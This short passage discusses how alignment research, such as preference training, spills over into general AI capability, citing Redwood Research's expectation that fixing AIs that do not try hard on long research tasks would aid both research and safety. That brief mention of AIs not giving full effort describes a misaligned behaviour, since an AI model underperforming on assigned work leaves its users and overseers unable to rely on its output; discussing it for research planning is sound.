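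Alignment work can have spillover too. Training models on human preferences was meant to make them behave as people wanted, but it also made them more useful in general. Redwood Research expects the same of some future alignment work, because poor alignment currently makes AIs less useful. If a company can't rely on an AI to try hard at a long research task, fixing that would help with AI research as much as with safety. A fair test of whether alignment work is a safer investment than conceptual training would therefore have to measure the spillover from both on the same model.
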